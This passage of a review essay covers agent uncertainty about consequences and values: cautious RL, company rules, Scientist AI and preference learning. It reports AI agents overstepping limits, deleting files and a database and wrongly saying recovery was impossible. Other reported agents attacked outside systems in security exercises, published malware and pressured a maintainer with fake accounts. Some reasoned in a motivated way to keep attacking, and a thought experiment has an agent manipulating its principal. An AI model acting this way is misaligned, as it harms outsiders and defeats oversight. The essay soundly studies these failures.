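Singha tested this in grid worlds with traps that gave a high observed reward but lowered the agent's true score. In the largest grid, a standard agent visited the traps about 4,290 times in the last 100 rounds of training, and the cautious agent visited them 274 times, a reduction of 93.6%. The cautious agent's average observed reward was 1.23, compared with 165.87 for the standard agent. Part of that fall was intended, because avoiding the traps meant giving up their high rewards. Where Singha reports true returns, the cautious agent still lost points overall, with a return of −4.0 compared with −19.8 for the standard agent.

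Both sources of disagreement helped the agent avoid traps. In a smaller test, the standard agent hit traps about 16 times on average. That fell to 9 with only the raters' disagreement, to 4 with only the disagreement among the agent's estimates, and to about zero with both. But the raters were simulated, and Singha had programmed one of them to score the traps erratically, which ensured that the raters would disagree about them. Real people may all make the same mistake, in which case their disagreement would not reveal the danger.

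The formula also works properly only for actions with positive estimated values. A larger divisor brings a negative value closer to zero, so an action worth −10 with a divisor of 5 scores −2, and the agent would prefer it to a certain loss of 3.

Ganguly and Křetínský (2026), in *Quantifying Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty*, propose RATTL, a method that makes an agent less cautious as it learns. The agent plans for the worst case among transition models within a certain distance of its average prediction, and that distance is proportional to the entropy of its beliefs. They prove that, under certain conditions, the plan's value lies between that of a permanently cautious plan and the average result for an agent that knew the truth.

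They illustrate the method with a bridge. Sprinting across costs 1 and crawling costs 20. Reaching the other side is worth 100 and falling is worth −1,000. A crawling agent always gets across, while a sprinting agent gets across only if conditions are benign. Under RATTL, the agent crawls until it is about 98.3% sure that conditions are benign. But an agent that maximised expected utility would switch at the same point. If α is the probability of benign conditions, sprinting is worth 1,100α − 1,001 and crawling is worth 80, which are equal when α is 1,081/1,100, or about 0.983. RATTL subtracts the same amount from both options, so its extra caution doesn't affect the choice near that point. The subtraction does distort the values, though. When α is 0.5, RATTL gives crawling a value of about −682, although crawling never fails, so an agent that could decline to cross would stay where it was.

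In *Learning from World Feedback*, Wang (2026) found that caution about the wrong quantity can make an agent less safe. A simulated robot had to cross an arena with eight fixed and four moving obstacles, using a learned model of how its surroundings would change. Wang added a penalty for routes on which several versions of the model disagreed, a common way to make such robots careful. The collision rate rose from 26% to 34%. Disagreement correlated at less than 0.15 with collision risk, because the versions could disagree about open ground and agree about a narrow gap beside an obstacle.

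Penalties based directly on danger worked much better. With the same model and planner, collisions fell to 14% when the robot used a predictor trained on earlier crashes, to 11% when it used the estimated time to a collision, and to 1% when it used the distance to the nearest obstacle. Wang limits the claim to settings where the robot can't see everything and a small error can cause a crash, and says penalising the model's uncertainty makes more sense elsewhere.

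Wang's robot had consequence uncertainty, but the amount of uncertainty poorly indicated how much harm might follow. Language-model agents have the same problem when they base their questions on entropy alone. The penalties that worked all relied on someone having already decided that collisions were the outcome to avoid.

### The rules companies write for their agents

AI companies also tell their models in plain language how to behave when they are unsure. The late 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec say that an agent working with little supervision should keep to a scope agreed with its user, including which side effects are acceptable and when it must pause for approval. The agent should also try to foresee and control side effects, which is a rule about consequences. A separate rule, about values, tells the model to weigh the harm of guessing the user's intent wrongly against the burden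 of asking.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tells Claude to be especially cautious about destructive actions, whatever the source of the doubt. It says the moment before such an action is usually when pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay. Because waiting for a person can waste a lot of time, Claude should look for ways to keep working, such as by making choices that people can see and reverse. The constitution also addresses value uncertainty by telling Claude not to take high-stakes actions that its principals would prohibit if asked.

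Microsoft's draft code of conduct, as THE Journal reported in September 2026, ranks human control above finishing a task. Under the draft, a model should fail at its task rather than work around the rules. This applies when the model is unsure what people want or what its actions will do, and also when it is sure of both but wrong.

Plain-language rules are easy to write for both kinds of uncertainty, but a model may not follow them. In 56 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, an agent failed to follow a user's explicit instructions, sometimes because a long session had pushed them out of its working memory. A model may follow a company's rules more reliably than a user's instructions, because the company can train the model on its rules. A staging area doesn't depend on the model remembering the rules.

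### The cost of caution

An agent that refuses every doubtful action is of little use. Suppose the storage agent considers 100 folders, each with a 2% chance of a bad loss, and deletes none of them. On average, it avoids two losses of 30 and gives up 98 gains of 10, so its principal is 920 worse off than if it had deleted them all. When Turner and colleagues set λ above 1 in their experiments, their agent never reached its goal. Cohen and Hutter cite an earlier study in which planning for the worst case did more harm than good.

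Doing nothing can also cause harm. The storage example gives inaction a value of 0, but the disk is nearly full. If it filled up overnight and the principal's backups stopped, inaction might be worth −40, and even a worst-case planner would delete at once and risk −30. Taking a snapshot first would be better still. An agent that measures side effects against doing nothing lacks this reason to act, because it receives no penalty for letting the disk fill up.

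What counts as doing nothing therefore matters. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* suggests that a driving agent should compare its actions with following the road, since ceasing to act could cause an accident. It also notes that this kind of default is hard to define without knowing the task. A designer who defines one has to know what will happen if the agent stops and which result people would prefer.

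## Whether values and forecasts can be learned and built separately

The people who can best forecast the effects of an agent's actions are often not the people entitled to judge whether those effects are acceptable. Some researchers therefore want to keep forecasts and values in separate parts of the agent, so that the right people can check each part. Separating them is difficult because the agent learns about both largely from what people do and say, and many combinations of wishes and beliefs can explain the same behaviour.

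### A world model and a specification

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes building AI systems around three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or at least a limit on the probability that it doesn't. Dalrymple and colleagues want the specification to express how much risk a society accepts, ideally as decided by collective deliberation. In the stronger versions of the proposal, specialists in each field audit the world model.

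For the storage agent, the specification might require that no file outside the folder change and that the chance of losing a backup stay below 1%. The principal can approve those rules without reading any code. The world model describes what the script does, and an engineer can check it without knowing which files the principal cares about. The two can also be updated separately, the world model when someone rewrites the script and the specification when the agent starts working for someone else.

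Separation also helps people judge how far to trust a guarantee. Suppose the verifier proves that the agent never breaks the specification according to the world model, and the world model has at most an ε probability of being wrong at each step. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the agent should then keep to the specification for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.1%, this lower bound is about 90% over 100 steps but only about 37% over 1,000.

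Yoshua Bengio, one of their co-authors, has proposed with other colleagues a machine that only makes forecasts and has no goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes the design, called Scientist AI. One part generates causal theories that could explain the available observations, and another uses those theories to estimate the probability of any answer to a question. Scientist AI could act as a guardrail for an ordinary agent by estimating the chance that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that chance is too high.

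*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the forecaster further, giving requirements and a formal safety argument but not a finished algorithm. One requirement is that when someone writes "Red is the best color" or "torture is wrong", the training data record only that this person wrote it. The forecaster can then learn what people value without adopting their values as goals. Another requirement is that developers never select a version of the forecaster for the effects its forecasts have on the world.

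Separate code, which people can audit, makes the choices. It compares the odds of harm if the system gives an answer with the odds if it stays silent. If a principal has a 1% chance of losing her backups without the script and a 20% chance if it runs, the odds rise from 1 to 99 to 1 to 4, or almost 25-fold. The code then checks whether that increase exceeds a threshold.

Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the probability of training a dangerous forecaster is at most

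C × R

R is the largest share that dangerous forecasters make up in any group of forecasters that fit the data about equally well, before training favours some over others. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the limit would be one in 10,000. The argument that R and C are small is less formal. It relies on the claim that serious harm would require many coordinated errors, which training does not reward. The guarantee doesn't cover accidental errors or misuse of a sound forecaster. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore treats Scientist AI as one component of a larger system that also has independent verification and operational controls.

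### Values inside the forecast

Both designs mainly separate forecasting from choosing, and what people want falls partly under forecasting. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a rule against harmful advice from a chatbot would need a very detailed world model, because whether advice does harm depends on many facts. In their self-driving car example, the world model includes models of people's preferences and objectives. Bengio and colleagues' forecaster could likewise estimate whether the principal needs her old files, since this is a fact about her. The 20% in case V would then be part of the forecast, just like the 20% in case C.

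Values can also distort a forecast. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* observes that an ordinary classifier has no preferences, but that a classifier trained with double weight on one class does. Suppose 20% of scripts are faulty, and the developers count each faulty script twice in training because they are worried about faults. Under the standard objective, the best-scoring forecast is then 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.8), or 33%. A guardrail that multiplied this 33% by the size of the loss would count the seriousness of faults twice. Someone who saw only the 33% couldn't tell how much the weighting had raised it.

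### What choices do not reveal

People's choices combine probability and value in much the same way. Suppose a principal refuses to run a script that would save her work worth 5. She may think it has a 20% chance of causing a loss of 30, or a 60% chance of causing a loss of 10. The expected loss is the same:

0.2 × 30 = 0.6 × 10 = 6

Watching her for longer may not help. If she runs such scripts whenever they save more than 6 and refuses whenever they save less, an observer learns the product precisely but still doesn't know either factor.

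An agent needs the separate factors if its own forecast is better than hers. Suppose it tests the script and finds a 10% chance of a loss, and running the script would save 2. Her past choices are consistent with a loss of either 30 or 10. The agent should leave the script alone if the loss is 30, because the expected loss is then 3, but should run it if the loss is 10, because the expected loss is then only 1.

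Economists have long tried to find out people's probabilities by offering them bets. Suppose a ticket pays 10 if the script fails, and the principal will pay up to 2 for it. She seems to put the chance of failure at 20%. But this assumes that money is worth as much to her after a failure as it is otherwise. If she would need money to recover her files, each unit might be worth three times as much to her after a failure. A price of 2 would then fit a probability of 1/13, or about 8%, because her expected gain would equal her expected loss:

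1/13 × 3 × (10 − 2) = 12/13 × 2

Economists call this state-dependent utility. It creates a general problem, because dividing the probability of a state by any positive number k and multiplying the utilities in that state by k leaves their product unchanged:

p(s) × u(a, s) = [p(s) / k] × [k × u(a, s)]

Hermerén, Brinck and colleagues, in *Value uncertainty and value instability in decision-making*, describe a 1990 result by Mark Schervish and colleagues, who showed that the classical methods of deriving probabilities from choices can't guarantee a unique answer, because even a prize that looks constant may be worth more in one state than in another. Different probabilities can therefore fit the same choices if the values are adjusted to compensate. The new probabilities may have to be rescaled to add up to 1, but this doesn't affect which action comes out best.

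### Behaviour and irrationality

The problem is worse if the observer doesn't know how rational someone is. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner includes everything between what the person wants and what they do, such as biases, forgetfulness and false beliefs. The paper assumes that the observer already knows how the environment works and what the person would do in every situation, so further observation would add nothing.

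Even this observer can't rule out any reward function, because some planner would turn it into the observed behaviour. Three absurd explanations, for example, fit anyone:

- The person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do at each moment, and succeeds.
- The person wants the opposite of what they do, and always chooses the worst action.

Scientists often prefer the simplest of the explanations that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. They show that, in any reasonable programming language, the absurd explanations are about as simple as any that fit. A sensible explanation is also about as simple as one in which the person has the opposite wishes and the opposite way of pursuing them. They argue, less formally, that sensible explanations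 are more complex than the absurd ones because a sensible explanation must account for many details of human bias, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

In one of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand. Only one pair of cards would let Bob win, but he has been playing as confidently as if he had it. Alice calls his bet rather than folding. Opposite wishes and opposite forecasts could each lead her to do this. She may want to win money and expect to, because Bob is unlikely to have those cards. Or she may be in love with Bob, want him to win, and think from his confident play that he probably does have them.

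### What breaks the tie

An observer could learn more by watching Alice play when she knows Bob's hand. If she knows she will win and calls, she presumably wants the money. The same approach works for the principal who refused to run the script. Suppose a dry run shows her that the script will certainly cause the loss, and she still refuses to run it even though it would save 20. Avoiding the loss must be worth more than 20 to her, so it is worth 30 rather than 10.

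An agent can also ask for her forecast separately from her values. If she says that each script in a group has a 60% chance of failing, the agent can check this by counting how many fail. Because events can test her forecasts but not her wishes, it often makes sense to estimate the probability first and then infer her values from her choices.

Armstrong and Mindermann suggest a third source of evidence, the process that produced the choice. If Alice were a program, an observer could see whether it estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. But this would help only if the program's variables were named accurately, and the variables in a human brain have no names.

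All of these methods need assumptions that behaviour alone can't justify, such as that Alice is trying to get what she wants or that the principal reports her forecasts honestly. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" and point out that people must already share many of them, because people often agree about what someone wants and when that person is being irrational. The result therefore rules out learning values from behaviour without any assumptions, but it gives much less reason to doubt an agent that starts with ordinary human assumptions and can talk to its principal. The choice of assumptions still matters. Dalrymple and colleagues note that many methods of learning reward functions are highly sensitive to how they model the people they learn from.

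### Learning preferences with a faulty world model

An agent that learns values from people's choices also has to know what they were choosing between. Suppose a clean-up script deletes backups, but the agent believes it leaves them alone. If its principal rejects every session in which the agent used the script, the agent may conclude that she likes clutter. Its wrong forecast would then have caused it to misjudge her values.

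In *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, Zolnouri and Cayci (2026) analyse how errors in a learned model of the world affect the reward function an agent learns. They study a version of reinforcement learning from human feedback in which people compare pairs of episodes. The agent can't observe the full state of the world, so it uses the model to estimate the state at each step. Errors in the model cause errors in these estimates, which in turn affect the episodes' features and the learned reward function.

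They prove that, after t steps, the average error in the agent's beliefs about the state is at most

(1 − αᵗ) / (1 − α) × c

where c limits the new error that the faulty model adds at each step, and α limits how much of the old error carries over. If α is 0.5, the total never exceeds 2c, however long the episode lasts. If α is 0.9, it can approach 10c.

The proof requires α to be below 1, which means roughly that the effects of earlier states must fade quickly. The storage agent's world probably doesn't meet this condition, since a deleted file stays deleted. The errors might still remain small, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary, though the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

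Zolnouri and Cayci also divide the error in the learned reward function into parts. One part shrinks as people make more comparisons. Another comes from the faulty model and doesn't shrink with more comparisons. A third comes from a technique for keeping the estimate stable. If an agent misunderstands its principal because it misunderstands its own script, it needs a better model of the script, because asking her to compare another thousand sessions won't correct the mistake.

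### One answer about two things

An answer in words can also contain information about both values and consequences. Suppose the storage agent thinks there is a 20% chance that the files matter and, independently, a 20% chance that the script is faulty. The principal knows the script well and will refuse if either is true. The agent asks whether to go ahead, and she says only "no".

She had a 36% chance of refusing, so the probability that the files matter rises to 0.2 / 0.36, or about 56%. The probability that the script is faulty rises by the same amount. The agent then makes a dry run:

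| What the agent has learned | Chance that the files matter | Chance that the script is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 20% |
| The principal said no | 56% | 56% |
| She said no, and the script is sound | 100% | 0% |
| She said no, and the script is faulty | 20% | 100% |

If the script is sound, she must have refused because the files matter. A faulty script would explain her refusal and give the agent no more reason than before to think the files matter. The agent can therefore learn something about her values from the dry run, which it could not do in case V.

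An agent with entirely separate modules would miss this. It would record 56% in each module, and the dry run would change only the one for consequences. The two doubts were independent before the principal answered, but her refusal made them dependent. The agent must either keep track of that dependence or ask her why she refused.

### Answers an agent would rather not hear

An agent that can predict the answer to a question may have a reason not to ask it. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) explores this with thought experiments called "cake or death". The agent thinks it equally likely that cakes are valuable and that deaths are. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask which is valuable.

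In the simplest version, the designer has mistakenly made the agent judge its future actions by its present mixture of values. If it asks, it has equal chances of baking one cake, which it now values at 0.5, and causing three deaths, which it now values at 1.5, for an average of 1. If it doesn't ask, it causes three deaths and gets 1.5, so it doesn't ask. A correctly designed agent would judge each action by the values that the answer supports. Asking would then be worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so it would ask.

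That correction isn't enough if the agent already knows that the answer will be "cake". If it asks, it will value only cakes, bake one and get a utility of 1. If it doesn't ask, its values will stay evenly divided between cake and death, and it will cause three deaths and get a utility of 1.5. It therefore prefers not to ask. If cakes were easier to produce than deaths, it would give up some utility to ask.

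Armstrong's remedy is a rule that no action may change the agent's expected probability that a given set of values is correct. Under this rule, an agent that knows it would be told "cake" must already value cakes, so it gains nothing by staying silent.

This rule can fail to cover statements that combine values with facts. Suppose the agent can make three of the easier thing or one of the harder thing, and will find out which is which before it acts. Cakes and deaths each have a 0.5 probability of being the valuable thing, so it expects to make three of the easier one and get 1.5. Now suppose a reliable person is about to tell it that the valuable thing is the harder one. The agent would then make one and get 1, so it would rather not hear this. But the statement leaves both probabilities at 0.5, so the rule doesn't apply. Armstrong extends the rule to probabilities conditional on any fact,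 such as cakes being harder to make.

A Bayesian agent that treats its principal's wishes as an existing fact satisfies the extended rule automatically, because asking about a fact doesn't change it. But if designers define the right values as whatever the principal says, the agent can change those values by influencing her answer. It could choose whom to ask, wait until that person is tired or ask leading questions, and Armstrong adds that it might eventually resort to bribes or threats. Unlike the AI in the argument about fully updated deference, this agent may not be trying to learn the true answer.

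Armstrong also describes an agent that is indifferent to changes in its values. It pursues its old values until the change and its new ones afterwards, and it gains nothing by causing or preventing the change. It therefore has no reason to manipulate its principal, but also no reason to ask her anything.

### Means and mistaken beliefs

Even a sincere answer may contain a forecast, because people often want one thing only for the sake of another. The storage agent's principal puts a value of 10 on clearing out the folder, but she may care only about avoiding a 50% chance that the disk will fill up, which would be a loss of 20. If she then orders a bigger disk, the clear-out is worth nothing, although she still wants the same things. A specification that gave it a value of 10 would be out of date, and an engineer who checked only the world model wouldn't notice.

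The designer could instead specify what she ultimately wants, but the world model would then have to predict much more. Dalrymple and colleagues consider using a measure that is easier to define and usually correlates with the real goal. They warn that the correlation may break down when a system optimises for the measure, a problem known as Goodhart's law.

A principal may also ask for something because she is mistaken. If she tells the agent to delete a folder because she thinks it holds only duplicates, her instruction doesn't show that she is willing to lose files that have no other copy. The agent can usually tell her about the mistake. It is harder to say what an agent should do if it thinks many of her decisions rest on mistakes.

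Under Armstrong and Mindermann's formal test, an agent overrides a person's preferences if it puts them in a situation where their own behaviour serves their reward function badly. Manipulative advertising is a mild example. But by this test, an agent also overrides a person's preferences if it fails to make them perfectly rational. An agent that served only the reward function would therefore do better by taking decisions away from anyone who made mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann say that their model doesn't yet capture self-determination. An agent could thus separate its principal's wishes perfectly from her mistaken forecasts and still treat her in a way she would hate.

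### Values that are not settled

The discussion so far has assumed that the principal has definite wishes, even if they are hard to discover. Hermerén and colleagues describe two ways this assumption can fail. In their sense, people have value uncertainty if they can't rank their own values or can't say how much more one matters than another. They have value instability if the ranking or the differences in importance change over time. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe an antibiotic may know exactly how it will affect the patient and contribute to bacterial resistance, but not know which effect matters more.

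Their most difficult case, which Sahlin developed with Anders Castor, concerns a three-year-old with neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer. The cancer has come back after a stem-cell transplant, and her parents and doctors must decide whether to continue treatment that may cause her considerable suffering. With each relapse, the chance of success becomes harder to estimate. The parents also become less sure of their values. Their view of the right decision may change from one hour to the next, even when her condition and their information stay the same.

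In this case, the worsening forecast helps to unsettle the parents' values, and a better forecast might not settle them again. Armstrong's problem also applies, because the parents have no fixed wish that asking could reveal. If they would say "stop" after a sleepless night and "continue" the next afternoon, the agent determines their answer by choosing when to ask. It could do this without intending to manipulate them, for instance by asking whenever its schedule allowed.

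Hermerén and colleagues suggest more research and more time for reflection when people are unsure of their values, but they are less hopeful about a remedy when values keep changing. They also argue that certainty isn't always better, since people who act as if they were sure in a very hard case may make serious mistakes they later regret. If an agent pressed the parents for a number to put in its reward function, they would give it one, but they might no longer accept that number the next day.

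### Whether value uncertainty is only unfinished work

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, distinguish two sources of a designer's uncertainty. Designers have empirical uncertainty when they don't know the facts. They have specification uncertainty when they know enough to write something down as a computer program but haven't yet put in the time and effort. A designer can have both kinds of uncertainty about the transition model. Marklund and colleagues hold that uncertainty about the reward function is only specification uncertainty, because they assume that people could in principle specify their own preferences if they had enough time.

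If this is right, designers need observations to improve their forecasts but only careful thought to improve their statement of values, which is a good reason to develop the two separately. The approach also handles preferences about means, at least in theory. The reward function applies to complete states of the world, so the value of clearing out a folder is calculated from the transition model each time rather than stored.

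But Marklund and colleagues present this as an assumption about designers' own preferences. Someone who builds an agent for strangers can't discover by thinking harder whether a particular user treasures her old photographs, because that is an empirical question. The assumption is doubtful even for a person's own preferences if their values are unsettled. The child's parents could spend another week on the question and change their minds several more times. They might reach a stable view with unlimited time, but the treatment decision can't wait that long.

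Even if the assumption holds, learning about the world can still reveal what people value. In Marklund and colleagues' own example, the state of the world is a position on a grid of 48 × 48 squares, with one square that people most want to be near and another that they most want to avoid. If nobody deploys an agent, the state moves one square closer to the desired square with a probability of 0.8 at each step, because people are working towards it, and otherwise stays where it is. Anyone who watches for long enough to predict these movements will also learn which square people want to be near.

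The same is true of a principal's disk. She has kept some folders for years, backed up a few of them twice, and left others untouched since the day she made them. An engineer who studied the disk only to predict a script's effects on it would also learn a lot about which files she would miss.

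## What recorded failures of autonomous agents show

If an agent does harm because it lacks a fact, whether about the effects of its actions or about what people want, supplying that fact should prevent the harm. Researchers can use this to test explanations of real failures. They can return to a point just before a recorded failure, add the missing fact and run the agent from there many times. If the agent no longer does the harm, ignorance probably caused it. If it still does, better information alone wouldn't have prevented the failure.

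### Lost files and a deleted database

In July 2025, the product manager Anuraag Gupta asked Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, to move the contents of one folder into a new one. By Gupta's account, the command to create the new folder failed, but the agent went on to move the files as if it had succeeded. On Windows, moving a file to a folder that doesn't exist can instead rename the file to the folder's name, so each file overwrote the one before.

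Gupta's request was clear, so asking about it would not have helped. The agent misread what its own command had done, and listing the folders would have revealed the mistake. But the agent was certain that the folder existed, so if it had calculated the value of information, it would have assigned no value to looking and wouldn't have looked. Only a fixed habit of checking the result of every change would have saved the files.

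The same month, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent made by Replit. He had ordered a freeze on all changes, but the agent ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then wrongly told Lemkin that nobody could restore the database.

The agent's principal had already stated their wishes plainly, so asking again would hardly have helped. The agent later said that it had "panicked", but a language model's explanation of its past conduct is weak evidence of the cause. It may have misjudged the command's effect, or the instruction may have lost its influence during a long session, and nobody can tell which without replays. Replit responded by separating live databases from development ones, which protects the data in either case.

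### Break-ins during security exercises

Anthropic had the records it needed to run replays, and published the results in September 2026 as *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. In four incidents, its Claude models broke into outsiders' systems during "capture the flag" exercises, in which an agent hunts for a hidden piece of data on a practice network. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. They were also not told which systems they were allowed to attack. They therefore had false information about what their actions could affect and incomplete information about what the people instructing them wanted.

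In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the first three incidents. At the time, the company thought the models had attacked real systems because they believed those systems were part of the simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September because the replays pointed to biased reasoning and recklessness. The replay results also differed from model to model.

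Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one in its exercise. It downloaded the company's user data and deleted a user's account. When researchers interrupted a replay of the episode to ask, it identified the company as real in 89% of its answers. In 75%, it also said that it had authorisation. Asked what the system was, it gave average probabilities of 47% for a real company that had agreed to take part, 27% for something built for the exercise and 25% for an unrelated company.

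In unaltered replays, Opus 4.7 acted against the company's system about 69% of the time. Adding more evidence that the business was real left the figure at about 67%. A notice on the system saying that access was not permitted reduced it to about 23%, and nearly all of those cases involved reading data rather than changing it. A note from the operator forbidding access reduced it to zero. Opus 4.7 did not know what its principal would allow, and it should have asked. The storage agent would have gained most from asking when the chance of a bad loss was 25%. Opus 4.7 mentioned ownership or authorisation in its reasoning in only 1.5% of replays, although it conceded every time that it had no permission once someone asked who had granted it.

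An unreleased research model made a different mistake: it checked its situation but misread the results. After its practice target shut down automatically, the model tested whether the internet it had reached was real, concluded that it was inside a complete replica, and attacked unrelated systems. When researchers showed the same test results one at a time to a separate copy of the model, the copy took 66% of them as signs of the real internet, compared with 31% for the original.

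The research model eventually recognised a real company's name and stopped. In replays from that moment, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. When researchers wrote into its reasoning that the situation was real, it stopped every time, and when they wrote that it was simulated, it never did. Its conclusion about whether the situation was real therefore guided its actions. It would probably have misread another test of the network too, but a fresh copy of the model could have checked its interpretation.

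The fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task eight times, but the command for doing so didn't work, and it eventually broke into an outsider's machine. Anthropic has studied this incident less closely. In every replay where the research model's instructions allowed it to end an impossible task without penalty, it also chose to give up, within four turns of losing its target.

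Claude Mythos 5's behaviour is the hardest of the four cases to explain by ignorance. It published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. When separate copies of Mythos 5 were shown the results of its actions out of context, they classified 79% as coming from real systems. During the incident, its reasoning clearly identified the systems as real about 1% of the time.

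Researchers then added evidence that the internet was real, at the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to the plan. With this evidence, the model wrote 88% of the time that its target might be real, up from about 11%, but it still went ahead about 45% of the time, the same rate as without the evidence. A blunt statement that the address was on the public internet, not a replica, stopped it from using that route, though in 22% of replays it then looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

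### Attacks on a target described as real

After its own incident in July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, tested the same model, Mythos 5, more closely. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the maintainer rejected the code and that AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

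The model had a target and a short list of forbidden systems. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) adds that nobody had told the models to avoid the internet. Cyber Daily reports that a configuration error left the exercise with no apparent solution, and that AISI hadn't realised a model with safety training would need explicit instructions not to deceive people. So in the original incident, the model may have been ignorant of both the effects of its actions and what people wanted.

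The replays removed most of that room. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) outlines them, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. On long tasks, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and removed wording that misleadingly described real people as simulated. They then added up to 16 clarifications, including that the attack would affect real people, that the maintainer had no known connection with the exercise and that the maintainer was out of scope.

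The model could continue for up to 50 turns, while a program with no internet access simulated the results of its actions. There were 25 continuations at each of nine levels of clarification, from none to all 16. A continuation counted as an attack if the model carried one out, attempted one or prepared for one. Separately, the model was given the same summaries and asked whether attacking would harm a real person and whether it was in scope.

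With about four factual clarifications, Mythos 5 began to describe the attack as harmful and out of scope more often than not. With all 16, it still attacked in 25 of 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section ordering it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25.

Samples of 25 leave some uncertainty about the exact rates. Attacks in 25 of 25 cases are compatible with a true rate as low as about 86%, and attacks in 3 of 25 with one between about 3% and 31%. These ranges are far apart, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference.

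Like Mythos 5, five other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked. The gap between what models said and what they did depended partly on the question. When researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap.

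The cases differ in what each agent had to go on and in which check could have helped:

| Agent | Information about effects | Information about wishes | Check that could have caught the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | Misread a failed command | Clear request | Looking for the new folder |
| Replit's agent | Unclear | Order to change nothing | A barrier around live data |
| Opus 4.7 | Knew the company was real | No list of permitted systems | Asking who had given permission |
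| Research model | Misread its own tests | No list of permitted systems | A second reading of the tests |
| Mythos 5, Anthropic's exercise | Discounted strong evidence | No list of permitted systems | A barrier to the internet |
| Mythos 5, AISI's replays | Statement that real people would suffer | Statement that they were out of scope | A barrier, or refusal by the maintainer |

### Why the information did not stop Mythos 5

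There is evidence against the explanation that Mythos 5 didn't believe the clarifications. Disbelief would have been correct, since these replays were simulated, as security exercises usually are. But Mythos 5 considered in only 9% of the replays whether its results were simulated. A model that disbelieved the clarifications also should have said, when asked, that nobody real would be harmed.

That second argument is weaker than it looks, because the researchers compared the attacks with answers the model gave before it resumed work. In another experiment, they repeated the questions after every turn, with all 16 clarifications in place, and Mythos 5 answered more and more often that the maintainer was simulated. It may therefore have doubted the clarifications by the time it acted. New evidence doesn't explain the change, though. Another model reviewed what Mythos 5 had seen in these 25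 runs and found that the evidence pointed away from a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs, and towards a link in only one.

Doubt wouldn't have justified the attacks anyway. In a replay of Anthropic's incident, Mythos 5 estimated a 5% chance that its target was real. Let G be the value of solving the exercise if the target is simulated, and L the harm of attacking if it is real. Going ahead is worthwhile only if

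0.95 × G > 0.05 × L

so L must be less than 19 times G. Few people would accept that for a break-in committed to solve a practice puzzle. When researchers asked why it was continuing, Mythos 5 lowered its estimate to between 1% and 2%, which raises the permissible harm to between 49 and 99 times G. It had received no new evidence about the target.

Järviniemi and colleagues think this is motivated reasoning, in which a model reaches whatever conclusion lets it continue. They identified 15 kinds of bad argument in the models' answers about the maintainer. One was that the dates must be fake because they were in 2026, even though it was 2026. Every bad argument supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 produced more of them than any other model tested, including less capable ones from the same company, so a lack of ability is an unlikely cause.

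They suspect that training rewards models for finishing tasks and so favours this kind of reasoning, but they had little information about how Anthropic trained the model. Anthropic, which had that information, found no single cause. It found biased reasoning in records from reinforcement learning, but the rate didn't increase as training went on, which is evidence that training didn't reward it directly. Adding training tasks designed to teach good conduct reduced the biased reasoning. The earlier models' attempts to quit support a weaker version of the suspicion, that an agent with no accepted way to give up will keep looking for something to attack.

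Alternatively, the model may have the relevant knowledge but not use it when choosing an action. Anthropic's researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 55% of the time if it had taken one turn in between, and 40% after three, even though it could still read the reminder. If a fact loses influence this quickly, designers can't rely on stating a rule once, and would do better to repeat it before each serious action or have a separate system apply it.

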